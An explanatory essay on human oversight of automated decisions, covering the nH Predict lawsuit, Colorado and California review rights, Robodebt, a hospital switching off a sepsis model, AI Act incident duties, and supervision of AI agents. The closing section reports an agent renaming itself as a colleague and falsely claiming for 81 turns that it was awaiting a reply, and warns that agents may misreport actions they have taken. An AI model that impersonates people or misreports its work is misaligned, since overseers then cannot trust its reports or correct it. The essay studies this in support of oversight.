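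A random sample of refusals gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022 the same inspector general published such a review, in which doctors and coding experts examined requests that 15 large insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals that year, so the overturn rate would have overstated the share of wrong refusals about sixfold. If 13% of refusals in 2024 were wrong, that would still be over half a million.

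### The nH Predict lawsuit

The lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool belonging to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has made one overturn rate well known. The tool compares patients with earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more until he died. His estate and other families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care.

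Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% error rate news reports often attribute to nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, patients proved 0.18% of the refusals wrong, and it is unknown how many of the rest were wrong. Potter, a critic of the industry, makes a stronger point about incentives, citing internal documents which showed that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the tool's projections and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Someone who can lose her job for departing from a prediction doesn't have the authority that meaningful review requires.

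UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, who can approve care but not refuse it, and about 122 doctors, who alone can refuse it and do so without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay, and then approve more days or refer the case to a doctor.

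On this account, nH Predict helps determine when a case may be escalated, which can affect the result even though the tool does not decide the case. If it predicts a short stay, the coordinator may review the file sooner and more often, and each review gives a doctor another chance to end the payments. According to the filing, members get the detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if they appeal. They must therefore decide whether to appeal before seeing it, which may be one reason so few do.

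The American Hospital Association (AHA) notes that, according to the inspector general's figures, naviHealth refused 14% of requests for admission to nursing facilities, more than other contractors did, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These figures don't settle the dispute because they cover admission decisions from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023.

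In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the case could end without a finding on the tool's accuracy. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over more documents, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

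No court has yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for them to request this, and a trial could start from about 6 December 2027. Both dates may have changed, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and required the parties to propose new dates for others.

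Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that UnitedHealth's review of its own medical policies found minor problems in how the company writes its criteria but did not examine how it applies them. An organisation with sound rules can still refuse the wrong people, and a review of the rules alone would not reveal this.

### Deadlines for a review in Colorado and California

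From January 2027, people in Colorado can ask for human review of an adverse decision that a covered system materially influenced. Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, a deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. A person who asks for more information about the system should get it within 15 days. It makes sense to ask for this information first, so the person can tell the reviewer what to look for.

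According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), the August draft of the rules required the reviewer to have the power to override the decision and, where feasible, to be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Some of the draft's details may have changed before adoption. If the complaint was that the system had malfunctioned, the deployer could repair it and run the case again. If it was that the system had considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably have to look at new evidence from the applicant. The distinction is useful because rerunning a working model with a bad label would only reproduce the same result.

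The statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft listed factors for judging this, including the deployer's size, the cost of the review and whether the harm could be undone. It presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need. Seyfarth adds that deployers would have had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. For a tenant or a benefit claimant, that could matter more than the 45-day limit, because she might otherwise lose her home before the review was finished.

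California's rules, which start on the same day, give people a right to opt out of covered automated decisions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers the information they submit and has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses will probably prefer appeals, because an opt-out requires a second way of deciding for everyone who asks, whereas an appeal requires a review only when someone contests a decision. Some hiring systems that only assess whether a candidate can do the work are also exempt from the opt-out, so a rejected candidate may get neither option.

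### Warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use machine learning, shows how an organisation can ignore warnings from many sources. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with the annual income in their tax records, divided the annual figure by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. It then counted some of her benefits as a debt unless she could prove otherwise, which could require payslips from years before. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about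 433,000 people.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) traces what happened to the warnings. In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless said no change in the law was necessary. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department that ran the scheme about debts that people didn't owe. Managers discussed her concerns with her, but the averaging continued. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left it as a draft.

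Appeals also failed as a warning about the scheme, which the Commission called "neither fair nor legal". From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government accepted the result for those individuals and didn't appeal to a higher tribunal, which would have published its ruling. Carney's decisions stayed private, and the government continued to claim debts from other people on the same basis. It gave up the practice only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

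Anyone could have understood the formula that drove the debts in a minute. The problem was that the people who understood it had no power to stop it, because that power lay with people who had promised savings that depended on it. The Commission recommended, among other things, that departments identify tribunal decisions with wider consequences and tell senior staff about them.

A deployer can make such warnings harder to suppress by logging each one, giving it to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system, and requiring a written answer by a fixed date. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, gives organisations seven days to acknowledge a report and three more months to say what they have done about it. Three months is too long if a system is sending thousands of wrong demands a week, so the person who receives the report also needs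 the power to suspend the system while investigating.

### Who can switch a system off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the model was producing too many false alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. The committee could act without knowing which inputs were responsible because it had clear evidence of a problem, the authority to switch the model off and a workable fallback. Doctors could look for sepsis as they had before the model existed.

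For the benefit agency above, the written plan might let any shift manager pause the system if more than 6% of decisions in the random sample are wrong, if an important data feed fails or if a decision seriously harms someone. The bar for pausing can be low, because the system may keep running all weekend if a manager has to wait for a director's approval. Restarting should require more evidence and a second person's approval, preferably from someone who isn't responsible for the system's savings.

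Finding a replacement is harder for the agency than it was for the hospital. Deciding all 2,000 claims by hand at 12 minutes each would take 400 hours a day, or about 54 people, and the agency has eight. It could go back to an earlier version of the model, although that won't help if both versions use the same faulty data. It could use a simple rule to grant the clearest claims and have staff decide the urgent ones while the rest wait. It could also keep the model but let it only approve claims, so that nobody loses money because of a fault. The agency should rehearse each option before launch, since staff who haven't decided a claim unaided for two years may be slow at it. It also has to find and correct the wrong decisions it made before the pause.

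Under the AI Act, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer must also report any serious incident, meaning a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm counts even if the system caused it indirectly, for example when a doctor relied on a wrong output.

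The deployer must tell the provider about the incident immediately. The provider must normally report to the national authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure. For the uses in Annex III, the deployer's duties begin on 2 December 2027. The provider's reporting duty is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on those uses before then.

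A deployer that doesn't know what drives its system will often be unsure whether the system caused the harm. The Act deals with this by requiring a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and by allowing the first report to be incomplete. A good log therefore helps a deployer report on time as well as answer individual complaints.

### Agents that act on their own recommendations

An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by reading a claim, writing to an employer and starting a payment. It may go from recommendation to action with no person in between, so the deployer has to build in a pause.

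Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach and to require human approval at set points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Requiring approval only at set points is also sensible because it reduces the workload. If agents handle 200 tasks a day in 40 steps each, approving every step at 30 seconds each takes about 67 hours a day. If only two steps in each task are hard to undo, reviewing just those for two minutes each takes about 13 hours.

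Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people won't keep approving every step. New users of its coding agent let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving steps to watching and stepping in. This works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is a poor way to supervise payments because an interruption may come after the money has gone.

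Agents also can't be relied on to escalate their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one case from earlier research, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on waiting time would have brought a person in. The 95 runs were mostly benchmark tasks, and a language model classified the failures, so the percentages are a rough guide at best to agents in a bank or a hospital.

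Stopping an agent often takes more than returning it to its state before the error, which would have been enough in only 35 of the study's 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere, and with current tools, a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Whoever suspends an agent therefore has to withdraw its access to accounts, cancel queued actions, and get a list of completed actions from the bank or the mail server, because the agent may report them incorrectly.
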